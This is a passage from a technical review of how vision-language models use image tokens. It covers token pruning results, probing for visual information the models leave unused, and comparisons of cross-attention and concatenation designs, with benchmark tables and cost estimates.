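Missing parts of the object probably account for much of the rest. A model that finds an object's extent from the positions of its tokens can't draw an accurate box if a method has discarded the tokens at the edge. Nüwa reduces this problem by dividing the grid into regions, so that the tokens it keeps cover the whole picture. It chooses representative tokens in each region and merges nearby tokens into most of them. Without the division into regions, its score for locating objects at 128 tokens fell from 45.1 to 6.4, while its GQA accuracy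 fell only from 60.2 to 59.6.

Nüwa later discards more tokens inside the language model, based on their similarity to the question. Discarding them at random instead lowered the RefCOCO score only from 45.1 to 44.3, so using the question to choose tokens adds little once the method has covered the image evenly.

Reported losses on text reading vary partly because researchers run TextVQA in two ways. Endo and colleagues gave the model only the picture and the question. They point out that some earlier pruning studies also put the output of a text-recognition program into the prompt, which lets a model answer without reading the picture. Several studies appear to have done this, judging by their scores before pruning. Yin, Fan and Huang and their colleagues all report 58.2 for unpruned LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Jha and Kim (2026) report 48.6. *CAPA*, Jha and Kim's paper, found that keeping an evenly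 spaced quarter of the tokens after layer 5 lowered the score to 33.0. The small losses on TextVQA in the other studies may therefore understate how much reading depends on the image tokens.

### Four reasons why a model can spare a token

In the photograph of the man in the yellow shirt, a patch in the middle of the shirt may be unnecessary because the patch beside it holds the same colour. A researcher can test for such duplicate content by removing each copy alone and then both together. Schaumlöffel and colleagues did this with InternVL3.5, which receives two copies of most objects, and only removing both did much damage.

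A patch of the street behind the man holds different information, but the question about his shirt doesn't need it. Choosing the tokens for one question and then asking another can separate irrelevant content from duplicates. Kaduri and colleagues came close to this test by choosing tokens for a description and using them to answer other questions. The losses on position and landmarks show that some of the discarded content was not duplicated. *VisiPruner*'s ten tokens have not been tested this way. They depend on the question, so the other 566 may hold a lot of information that another question would need.

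By the last layers, even the shirt's own tokens can be removed, because text positions have already copied its colour. Endo and colleagues test for this copying by removing the same tokens before the language model and checking whether the score drops further. They found almost no further drop for cuts after layer 3. Copying is the more likely reason that tokens can be removed in *VisiPruner*'s final step, since the ones it removes around layer 24 had influenced the last position earlier. Cuts around layer 16 are harder to interpret. Endo and colleagues found that pruning there does little damage and attribute this to the better ranking of tokens, but copying could also contribute. Running their control on those cuts would help separate the two explanations.

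Finally, the benchmark may need little vision. A model could answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana without using the image. Testing the model without the image detects such questions, and testing it with a deliberately poor selection of tokens detects those that need only a rough impression of the image. The coarse-image results also suggest that the benchmarks need little vision. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with pooled image tokens, which reportedly halved their number, its scores on the four tests fell by only 1.0 to 1.8 points.

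Several of these reasons can apply at once, and which ones apply varies by task. For locating objects, most image tokens are not dispensable in any of the four senses, at least in LLaVA-1.5.

### Results on newer models

Jha and Kim tested pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Their method, CAPA, ranks each image token by the length of its attention contribution to the current position, the same quantity that Basu and colleagues measured. This ranking keeps attention sinks with large value vectors but gives low scores to those with tiny ones.

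The table gives accuracy when each method keeps a quarter of the image tokens after layer 5 in LLaVA-1.5 or layer 3 in the other two models.

| Test | Model | All tokens | Evenly spaced | FastV | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6 | 33.0 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 | 80.8 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| TextVQA | InternVL3-8B | 80.9 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 80.9 |
| MMBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.0 | 61.3 | 62.4 | 62.8 |
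| MMBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.2 | 74.1 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| MMBench | InternVL3-8B | 84.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 84.8 |

Both newer models can still read text from an evenly spaced quarter of their image tokens, and they do this much better than LLaVA-1.5. A plausible reason is that their tokens hold more duplicate content, because newer models often take in pictures at a higher resolution, so several tokens can cover a word that falls on one or two in LLaVA-1.5. The text tokens could also have copied some of the content in the first three layers, before the image tokens were removed. Removing the image tokens before the language model would test that.

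CAPA does better than FastV in all six rows, but Qwen2.5-VL still loses four points on MMBench. Jha and Kim describe the ranking as choosing tokens afresh for each word of the answer, which is more lenient than a single cut. Some of their figures may be unreliable, since InternVL3's MMBench score with CAPA is 84.79 whether the cut comes after layer 3, 11 or 21, which would be a surprising coincidence.

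Jha and Kim also tried to save computation without removing image tokens. In 10 to 12 layers of each model, they replaced the feed-forward network at image positions with a single multiplier for each dimension. They chose layers where the network hardly changed the direction of the image tokens' states (the cosine between the states before and after it was above 0.96). LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 score fell only from 76.6 to 75.5, but InternVL3's MMMU score fell from 55.4 to 49.3. A long vector's direction changes little even when an update matters, so a high cosine is a poor guide to which updates a model can do without.

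Both newer models date from 2025, and later Qwen and InternVL models may respond differently to pruning. None of Jha and Kim's six benchmarks requires a model to draw a box around an object, the ability that pruning damaged most in LLaVA-1.5.

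## Information that image tokens hold but the answer does not use

If a VLM says that a man's yellow shirt is white, either its image tokens lacked the right colour or the model failed to use it. A better image encoder would help only in the first case. Researchers have found the necessary information in the image tokens for many questions that models answered wrongly. The number of such cases depends on the task, and the tests for this information often use details that the model isn't given, such as the object's location.

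### Probes and direct readouts

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model unchanged. For a hidden state $h$, the simplest kind computes

$$p(\text{yellow} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. If the probe works on new pictures, $h$ contains information that helps to identify the colour. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports a striking case. Linear probes on the image encoders of LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5 scored at least 99.47% on two very simple visual tasks that the full models did poorly on.

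A direct readout solves the task from the encoder's vectors without a trained classifier, for example by checking which two patches have the most similar vectors.

The main objection to probes and lens readings is that both can find information the model never uses. Suppose a shirt token's hidden state is (3, 1) for a yellow shirt and (3, −1) for a blue one. A probe that uses the second number is always right. But if every attention head uses only the first number, the text positions receive the same content for both shirts.

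A probe can also succeed by guessing. To measure the score expected from chance, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrains each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. It notes that a score near chance doesn't prove that the information is absent, since another probe might find it. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites a warning from Liao and colleagues that probes can overstate how much a model's states depend on the picture unless researchers also test the probes with the image removed.

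### The image encoder compared with the full model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four image encoders with VLMs built from them. Each VLM connected a frozen encoder to a frozen Vicuna through a trained projector, so the encoder was the same whether it was tested alone or in the VLM.

In three of the six tasks, one picture has a reference dot, another has four labelled dots, and the goal is to find the labelled dot that matches the reference. The match can be the same part of a similar object (semantic correspondence), the same point in a scene under different light or from another angle (low-level matching), or a part with the same function (affordance). The readout selects the dot whose patch vector is most similar to the reference dot's. The other three tasks are to identify the closer of two objects, the one of two pictures that shares a style with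 a third, and the picture that shows a different object from the rest. Only the distance task needed a trained network on top of the encoder.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the encoders.

| Task | Chance | CLIP alone | CLIP VLM | With blank image | DINOv2 alone | DINOv2 VLM | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic correspondence | 25 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
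| Low-level matching | 25 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Affordance | 25 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Distance | 50 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Art style | 50 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Different object | 25–33 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On most tasks, the VLMs did little or no better with the picture than with a blank image. DINOv2 was the best encoder by itself on five of the six tasks but did not produce the best VLM on any.

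To find where the loss occurs, Fu and colleagues applied the readouts to the image tokens after the projector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy mostly held up, with the largest drops in the final layer, too late to affect the answer. They then trained up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, which helped only a little. Fine-tuning the language model improved accuracy more than fine-tuning the projector or the encoder on most tasks. They conclude that the bottleneck is how well the language model uses its visual information.

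But the VLM's test is harder, because the readout is given the dots' locations while the VLM has to find the dots, read their labels and relate two pictures. Fu and colleagues report that the original model did not consistently attend to the marked points in any layer or head, and that fine-tuning the language model improved this. Part of the failure therefore occurs in finding the right tokens, before the model compares their contents.

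The frozen Vicuna had also never been trained on images. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL showed similar gaps even though their developers had trained the encoders for use in those VLMs. On the affordance task, CLIP's readout was only 4.5 points above chance, so there was little information to lose.

The tasks may be especially hard because their answers, such as a particular point on a wall, have no obvious names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) finds that VLMs match things much better when they can name them, even though probes find enough information for matching in both cases. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The losses that Fu and colleagues found may therefore overstate how much visual information VLMs leave unused in ordinary questions about things with obvious names, such as a yellow shirt.

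### What the values at image positions contain

A probe on hidden states may use information that no attention head passes on. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by testing the values at image positions, which attention heads pass to the text.

The study tested three models and reports its main results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Four of the six tasks involved outlining objects, and the other two involved matching points between pictures or video frames. To outline a named object, for example, the study ran the object's name through the language model as text and selected the image positions whose values had the highest dot product with the result.

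The best values beat the projector's output on all six tasks. Accuracy at matching object parts was 46.1% for the values and 36.9% for the projector's output, and the scores for outlining described objects were 64.8 and 59.6. This comparison favours the values somewhat, because it uses their best result from any head and layer. The SigLIP encoder before multimodal training did better than the values on three of the outlining tasks, so some information may be lost before it reaches the language model.

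Values became gradually better at outlining objects up to layers 14–15, then much worse. Matching improved in layers 7–10 and then declined. Fu and colleagues found no such decline before the final layer, but they tested different models and examined the image tokens' hidden states rather than their values. Value matrices in later layers may stop passing on information that the hidden states still contain. The decline comes after the layers where text positions take in most of the image information they need, so it may not affect the model's performance much.

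Across 1,000 COCO images, some keys hardly varied with the picture. These keys were most common in the early layers and appeared again in the late ones. When Liu, Kamath and colleagues stopped the text from attending to them in the last ten layers, LLaVA-OneVision's score rose from 78.1 to 81.2 on POPE and from 173.3 to 179.0 on parts of MME. Blocking them in the early layers substantially hurt performance. They conclude that the late values behind these keys contain artefacts that damage perception. However, blocking also increases attention to everything else, and both benchmarks use yes/no questions, so a change in how often the model answers "yes" could contribute to the gains.

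To look for unused information, they tested the model and its image values on the same questions. The table shows percentages of all questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of questions the model got wrong multiplied by the chance of guessing correctly.

| Task | Model right | Model wrong, values right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts, four options | 36.0 | 7.5 | 16.0 |
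| Art style, two options | 53.8 | 33.3 | 23.1 |
| Visual similarity, two options | 79.3 | 18.5 | 10.4 |

Liu, Kamath and colleagues present the 33.3% as information that the model has but doesn't use. Random guessing would produce about two thirds of that figure, because it would be right on half of the questions the model missed. The remaining 10 points, and the 8 points that remain for visual similarity, are better evidence of unused information. For matching object parts, the values were less accurate than guessing on the questions the model missed, so this test gives no evidence of unused information.

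### Dividing errors into missing and unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues tried to estimate what share of a model's errors occur even though the image tokens contain the evidence for the correct answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in crowded photographs. They counted an error as a case of unused evidence if their probes detected both the object and its correct attribute.

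By this count, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were failures to use evidence. Since the probes make mistakes, the researchers also derived bounds. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with evidence present, and $d$ the share where the probes detect it. The probes miss at a rate $m_1$ when the evidence is present and $m_0$ when it is absent, so

$$1 - d = m_1\mu + m_0(1-\mu) \geq m_0(1-\mu), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mu \geq 1 - \frac{1-d}{m_0}.$$

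Nobody can observe $m_0$ directly, because nobody knows which errors lack evidence. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the rate at which the probes find nothing after 30% noise has covered the object. Their lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. For LLaVA, $1-d$ is 0.156, so the bound implies that the probes find nothing at a rate of about 0.69 after noise.

A similar argument gives an upper bound of $d/d_+$, where $d_+$ is the detection rate after blurring everything except the object. In LLaVA, this blurring raised detection only to 88.8%, so the upper bound is about 95%, which rules out very little.

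The lower bound depends on the assumption that the probes find nothing at least as often when evidence is truly absent as after noise. This assumption could fail when the object suggests its own attribute. In a dark photograph of a fire engine, the image tokens may rank "red" above other colours because fire engines are usually red, even if the tokens hold no evidence of this one's colour. Noise also hides the fire engine, which removes that clue, so the rate after noise could be higher than $m_0$. If $m_0$ were 0.4, the lower bound would fall to 61% for LLaVA and 25% for Qwen.

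Some errors may also be disagreements about words. The options for shape include both "round" and "curved", and a bowl could reasonably be either. If the annotators chose "round" and the model said "curved", the probes could provide good evidence for "round", and the answer would be counted as a failure to use it.

The researchers then increased attention from the text to the object's image tokens at every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their distinction between the two groups of errors, although the probes may detect clearer objects, for which errors are easier to correct. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, so too little attention to the object can't easily explain most of them.

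### When the language model makes up for weak image tokens

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested three VLMs with CLIP encoders by disabling selected parts of self-attention. Their paper, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, gives evidence that the language model does more than waste what the encoder provides, although the results from Fu and colleagues could suggest otherwise.

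CLIP's outputs usually contained semantic information that the language model could read directly. When the image tokens contained less context, the language model largely compensated and recovered performance. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found higher scores for values than for the projector's output, which also suggests that the language model can improve visual information.

In the retraining experiments on LLaVA-1.5, answering general questions hardly required the language model to mix information between image tokens. Takishita and colleagues show that the language model can do some of this mixing when needed. Their result is consistent with the evidence of unused information, because a model can repair the meaning of an image token and still fail to compare two points in different pictures.

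### Hiding irrelevant image tokens from the text

One possible reason a model leaves visual evidence unused is that irrelevant parts of the image draw attention away from it. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* by blocking text tokens from attending to some image tokens. Unlike pruning, this keeps the blocked tokens in the sequence, so other image tokens can still attend to them.

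The method needs no training. It runs one extra decoding step and records $d_i^\ell$, the highest attention that any text token gives to image token $i$ in layer $\ell$. It then measures how evenly this attention is spread over the layers:

$$E_i = -\sum_{\ell} p_i^\ell \log p_i^\ell, \qquad p_i^\ell = \frac{d_i^\ell}{\sum_m d_i^m}.$$

In a model with four layers, a token that receives 85% of its attention in one layer and 5% in each of the others has $E_i = 0.59$. A token with equal attention in all four has $E_i = 1.39$. The method treats tokens with high $E_i$ as less relevant and hides them first. It tests hiding between 10% and 90% of the tokens and chooses the share that most changes how evenly attention is spread over the image. Liu, Choi and colleagues report better results for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on tasks that include counting, reading text and avoiding hallucinations.

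A separate experiment estimated how much LLaVA-1.5-7B could gain from hiding tokens. It ranked tokens by average attention, tried a range of masks on each question, and counted the question as correct if any mask led to the right answer.

| Test | Ordinary mask | Best mask for each question | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 55.6 | 61.6 | 14% |
| TextVQA | 47.8 | 49.9 | 4% |
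| CountBench | 47.0 | 50.3 | 6% |

Hiding tokens adds no information about the picture, so if it corrects an answer, and the correction is not luck, the remaining tokens must already have held enough information. The experiment therefore supports the view that some errors occur because the model fails to use information the tokens hold. But it corrected few errors, even though the researchers used the right answers to choose the masks and made several attempts per question, which made lucky corrections more likely. Distraction that these masks can remove seems to explain only a small part of LLaVA-1.5's errors.

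As in other knockout experiments, the corrections may also come from the extra attention that the remaining tokens receive, so they don't show that the hidden tokens were harmful.

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that deeper layers often attend to the relevant region even when the answer is wrong, and that highlighting this region improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. For the errors that remain after such changes, the information may be missing, or the model may read it but fail to turn it into an answer. The gains from back-patching suggest that the information can also become usable too late. Applying Veikherman and colleagues' probes to the errors that masking doesn't correct would help show how many lack the information altogether.

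## Cross-attention designs compared with placing image tokens in the text sequence

Some VLMs pass image information to the text positions through separate cross-attention layers instead of concatenating image vectors with the text sequence. These layers take queries from the text and keys and values from the image. When researchers train both designs under similar conditions, cross-attention needs less compute for large images and performs nearly as well as concatenation on general questions, but it does worse on dense charts and infographics. Most experiments on how visual information flows have used concatenation models, so it is unclear how many of their findings apply to cross-attention.

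### Flamingo's gated layers

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue et al., 2022) popularized the cross-attention design. Its model joins a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. A resampler reduces the encoder's output to 64 vectors. New cross-attention layers, placed between the frozen language layers, read these vectors.

Untrained layers would normally disrupt a frozen language model. To prevent this, Alayrac and colleagues multiply the output of each new layer by a gate. If $h_i$ is the hidden state at text position $i$ and $V$ is the set of image vectors, the update is

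$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CA}(h_i, V), \qquad h_i' = \tilde{h}_i + \tanh(\beta)\,\text{FFN}(\tilde{h}_i).$$

CA is cross-attention, FFN is a new feed-forward network, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are trained numbers that start at 0. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the initial update is $h_i' = h_i$. Each frozen layer therefore receives the same input as it would without an image, so the model starts out identical to the text-only one.

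The gates can still learn from this starting point. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} = \left(1 - \tanh^2 \alpha\right) \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{h}_i} \cdot \text{CA}(h_i, V),$$

and the factor in front equals 1 at $\alpha = 0$. The training signal for the weights inside CA contains the factor $\tanh(\alpha)$, so it is zero at first. The gates move in the first training step, and the weights behind them begin to learn once the gates have opened slightly.

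Removing the gates lowered the overall score of the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable. The score was 68.8 with a cross-attention layer at every fourth language layer, but 59.8 with only one, in the middle. The single-layer version also had fewer trainable weights, so receiving image information at only one layer may not explain the whole gap.

When a prompt contains several images, each text position in Flamingo attends only to the latest image before it. Information about earlier images can reach that position only through the text positions that attended to them.

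### Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision is a later open model with cross-attention. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer, which makes eight for the 8-billion-parameter text model's 32 layers. Meta trained the added layers but kept the language model frozen, which preserves its performance on text.

Llama 3.2 Vision has gates like Flamingo's but no resampler, so the text can attend to all of the encoder's vectors. Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) also left the resampler out of their cross-attention model in *NVLM*. They found that a resampler helped with captioning photographs but made dense documents harder to transcribe, probably because it mixes patches and disturbs their spatial order.

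The cross-attention layers add about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A model that places image tokens in the text sequence needs only a projector, which is far smaller.

### How the two designs differ

*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) breaks the difference between the designs into separate choices. The table covers those that matter most for the flow of visual information.

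| | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to image vectors inside the language model | at every layer | usually none |
| Layers where text can read the image | all | only the cross-attention layers |
| Attention weights | image and text share one softmax | image and text have separate softmaxes |
| Image keys and values in memory | for every layer | for cross-attention layers only |
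| Earlier images | text can still attend to them | text often can't attend to them |

In the cross-attention design, each layer applies its own key and value matrices to the same image vectors. A later layer can pick out different content from these vectors, but it can't build on earlier layers' work because they don't change the vectors. In either design, the question doesn't affect the image vectors if the image comes before the question.

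To see the effect of a shared softmax, consider one attention head at text position $i$. Let $\bar{v}_V$ be the weighted average of the image values and $\bar{v}_T$ that of the text values. With scores $s_{ij}$, the head's output in the concatenation design is

$$\lambda_i \bar{v}_V + (1-\lambda_i)\bar{v}_T, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} e^{s_{ij}} + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

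The share $\lambda_i$ can be close to 1 at the word "shirt" and close to 0 at a comma. In cross-attention, by contrast, each head's weights on the image vectors always sum to 1, and a gate like Flamingo's has the same value at every text position.

When nothing in the image is relevant, a head in a concatenation model can put its attention on a text sink. A cross-attention head can attend only to image vectors, so some of those vectors may become sinks. I haven't seen a direct test of this prediction.

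Böhle and colleagues tested a version in which text attends to the image and to recent text in one softmax. On average, it scored about the same as ordinary cross-attention. This suggests that competition between image and text for attention weight has little effect on general benchmark scores, but the comparison is incomplete because this version also kept its separate text-only attention.

### A cost example

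Chen and colleagues' formula for the cost of one language layer, $c(n) = 4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$ for $n$ tokens, also works for comparing the two designs. With $T$ text tokens, $N$ image vectors, $L$ language layers and $K$ cross-attention layers, the totals are

$$C_{\text{concatenation}} = L\,c(T+N),$$

$$C_{\text{cross}} = L\,c(T) + K\left(2Td^2 + 2Nd^2 + 2TNd + 2Tdm\right).$$

The terms in brackets cover the text's queries and outputs, the image's keys and values, attention between text and image, and a feed-forward network for the text.

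For a model with the dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B ($L = 32$, $d = 4{,}096$, $m = 11{,}008$), processing 100 text tokens and 2,880 image vectors takes about $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ operations with the concatenation design. The cross-attention design, with eight cross-attention layers, takes about $1.40 \times 10^{12}$, or one twelfth as many. Neither figure includes the image encoder, which both designs need.

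The memory saving is smaller. Storing the image's keys and values at two bytes per number takes about 1.5 GB for 32 layers and 0.38 GB for eight.

Cross-attention's advantage depends on having many image vectors. With only 64 and a cross-attention layer for every language layer, the formula gives cross-attention about 17% more computation than concatenation. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. Its cross-attention model needed 10% more computation to run than its concatenation model, which also used a resampler with 64 outputs.

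Measured savings are also smaller than the example suggests. Dai and colleagues trained 34-billion-parameter models on 1,024 text tokens and 1,792 image vectors per sample. The cross-attention model processed 50.6 samples per second, compared with 28.8 for the concatenation model. The text was much longer than in the example, and both models also ran a 6-billion-parameter image encoder.

For video, the difference can be much larger. Suppose a model receives 100 frames, each with 256 image vectors and five words of text. A concatenation model that keeps everything stores 26,100 positions at each layer, while a cross-attention model that keeps only the latest frame stores 500 text positions and 256 image vectors. In a streaming test of this kind, Böhle and colleagues found that cross-attention used about a fifth of the memory and processed more than five times as many frames per second. Much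 of this saving comes from discarding old frames, which a concatenation model could also do.

### Frozen and tuned language models

Early comparisons between the designs were hard to interpret because the models also differed in their language models, encoders and training data. While developing Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, Laurençon and colleagues compared the two designs using the same language model (Mistral-7B), encoder and amount of data. They averaged scores on VQAv2, TextVQA, COCO captions and OKVQA, which needs outside knowledge.

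| Design | Language model and encoder | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, 729 image tokens | frozen | 51.8 |
| Concatenation, 64 image tokens | frozen | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention | frozen | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention | tuned | 67.3 |
| Concatenation, 64 image tokens | tuned | 69.5 |

The tuned models used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to fixed weights. When Laurençon and colleagues tried to train all the weights of the concatenation model, training became unstable. They report a 12.9-point gain from tuning this model, but their table shows a gain of 9.2.

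Cross-attention performed better than concatenation when the models were frozen, but worse when they were tuned. This is probably because a frozen language model has to process image tokens with attention it learned for text, whereas new cross-attention layers can learn to process images from scratch. Tuning lets the concatenation model adapt too. The cross-attention model also had more new weights. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports totals of 10 billion parameters for cross-attention and 8.3 billion for concatenation.

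Concatenation's 2.2-point lead is small and averaged over only four benchmarks. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* also notes that the comparison included no text-only tests, where tuning the language model could lower scores.

The effect of tuning or freezing the language model depends heavily on the training data. In Flamingo, tuning the language model instead of freezing it lowered the overall score by 8 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting its earlier training. Dai and colleagues found that freezing the language model in their cross-attention design during instruction training hurt performance on images, so they tuned it and added high-quality text data to preserve its text skills.

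### Charts, documents and reasoning

Dai and colleagues trained both designs on the same data and conclude that concatenating image tokens with the text is more accurate for reading text in images, while cross-attention is more efficient. Their development runs with a 34-billion-parameter language model give some idea of the size of the difference on DocVQA (scanned documents), ChartQA (charts), and MathVista (mathematical problems with pictures).

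| Test | Concatenation | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 87.4 | 80.9 |
| ChartQA | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| TextVQA | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MMMU | 52.0 | 54.1 |
| MathVista | 53.8 | 59.6 |

Judging by their batch sizes, the cross-attention model was trained on about 5.1 million samples and the concatenation model on about 2.6 million. The extra training could explain cross-attention's lead on MMMU and MathVista, but not its lower score on documents.

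In 2025, Böhle and colleagues compared the two designs more closely, training both from Helium1-2B, a text-only language model, under the same conditions. They also converted Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a concatenation model, to cross-attention by training new layers and the last four blocks of its encoder while keeping everything else frozen.

| Test | Helium, concatenation | Helium, cross-attention | Qwen, original | Qwen, converted |
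|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 80.0 | 75.9 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| DocVQA | 87.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 55.3 | 51.8 | 75.1 | 57.4 |
| TextVQA | 74.4 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 76.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 59.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| GQA | 54.0 | 54.3 | 61.0 | 59.0 |

With Helium as the language model, cross-attention scored within two points of concatenation on most tests but fell further behind on charts and infographics. The converted Qwen model lost more, possibly because its training was limited and its frozen language layers had learned to work with image tokens in the sequence.

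Cross-attention also kept more fine detail than compression did. On the three chart and document tests, the Helium models averaged 74.2 with all image tokens in the sequence, 71.2 with cross-attention and 62.7 when a resampler reduced the image to 128 tokens. Cross-attention therefore looks better than heavy compression for saving computation on documents.

Older cross-attention models had performed much worse. The 8-billion-parameter mPLUG-Owl3, for example, scored 55.9 on DocVQA, while the much smaller Helium model with cross-attention scored 85.8. Much of the earlier gap between the designs probably came from training rather than cross-attention.

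### Whether updating the image vectors helps

Böhle and colleagues also tested a cross-attention model that passed its image vectors through the language model's feed-forward networks. The average score rose from 54.7 to 56.0. The model improved at reading text and charts but did slightly worse on general questions. Training used much more memory, nearly as much as concatenation.

This agrees with the small loss that Fan and colleagues found when they retrained LLaVA-1.5 without feed-forward output at image positions. In both designs, feed-forward updates to image vectors seem to help a little.

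LLaVA-1.5 became much worse at locating objects without attention among image tokens, and an ordinary cross-attention model has no such attention in its language model. None of the nine image benchmarks that Böhle and colleagues used requires the model to draw a box around an object, so their results may not show the largest drawback of leaving image vectors unchanged. But the encoder gives each vector information about its position in the image, and a model trained with cross-attention might learn to use that information.

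### Hybrid designs and DeepStack

Some models combine features of both designs. Dai and colleagues built a hybrid that places a reduced copy of the whole image in the text sequence, while the text tokens attend to the detailed tiles through cross-attention. It processed 36.2 training samples per second, between the speeds of the other two models, and they report that it was particularly good at reasoning about images. A simpler change is to insert the image tokens into the sequence at a later layer, which hardly affected LLaVA-1.5's scores when Fan and colleagues retrained it that way.

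Qwen3-VL uses an intermediate design called DeepStack. Its image tokens are in the text sequence, but the model also takes features from several layers of the image encoder and adds them to the image tokens at early layers of the language model. At image position $i$, the update becomes

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell} + u_i^{\ell},$$

where $u_i^{\ell}$ is the added encoder feature. It is zero in the later layers. The sequence doesn't get longer, and text can read the image tokens at every layer as usual.

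DeepStack complicates experiments on the early layers. If a researcher replaces the image tokens of a yellow shirt with those of a blue one after layer 1, and the model adds more encoder features at layer 2, the added features still come from the yellow shirt unless the researcher replaces them too. Later layers then receive a mixture of both pictures, so a low restoration score at layer 1 could mean that the replacement was incomplete.

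Token ablation has the same problem, because replacing image tokens before the language model leaves the features added later in place. With the logit lens, a new word at an early layer may come from an added feature rather than from the language model's own processing.

This probably doesn't change the main conclusions that Salazar and colleagues drew from Qwen3-VL. Their test comparing the two routes patched only question tokens, to which DeepStack adds nothing. When they patched several neighbouring layers at once, the results matched the single-layer results. They also replicated their key findings in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, which don't use DeepStack. I am more cautious about the exact layer where visual information first appears or moves in Qwen3-VL.

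### Evidence from inside cross-attention models

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.2 11B with two concatenation models, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. The tests used simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, where each point had its own combination of colour and shape. All three models could count a single point, but none could count 16.

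The researchers then trained linear probes to predict a point's coordinates. The probes were 100% accurate on the image encoders of all three models. In Llama 3.2's language model, accuracy rose gradually, with a clear jump after the first cross-attention layer, but never reached the encoder's level. Accuracy fell sharply in LLaVA-OneVision's language model and stayed fairly high in InternVL3's.

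The jump in Llama 3.2 shows the coordinates reaching the text. Its language model has hidden states only at text positions, and these can't contain anything from the image before the first cross-attention layer.

The lower accuracy after that is harder to interpret. Tartaglini and colleagues see it as a sign of a bottleneck between the encoder and the language model, but a text position doesn't need to hold every point's coordinates, because later positions can attend to the image vectors again. Better evidence for a bottleneck is that Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision answered much more accurately when the researchers gave them the correct coordinates as text. Since the problem appeared in both designs, cross-attention alone doesn't seem to cause or solve it.

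Tartaglini and colleagues also ran causal patching, but only inside the image encoders. Swapping the patches that showed the points always changed the answer when done before the first encoder layer. It worked less often in deeper layers, as information about the points spread to other patches. This agrees with the ablation results from LLaVA, in which tokens neighbouring an object held some of its content.

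*Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that the same image vectors received the most attention across Llama 3.2's cross-attention layers. Attention weights alone can't show whether these vectors contain the most useful content or are the attention sinks that a separate softmax would encourage.

Flamingo's gates give another indication of where a model reads the image. In the 3-billion-parameter version, all the gates opened during training, and they tended to open further in deeper layers. This seems to conflict with the finding that LLaVA hardly needs the image in its last layers, but Alayrac and colleagues warn that a larger gate doesn't necessarily mean a larger contribution, because the size of a layer's output before the gate may also change with depth.

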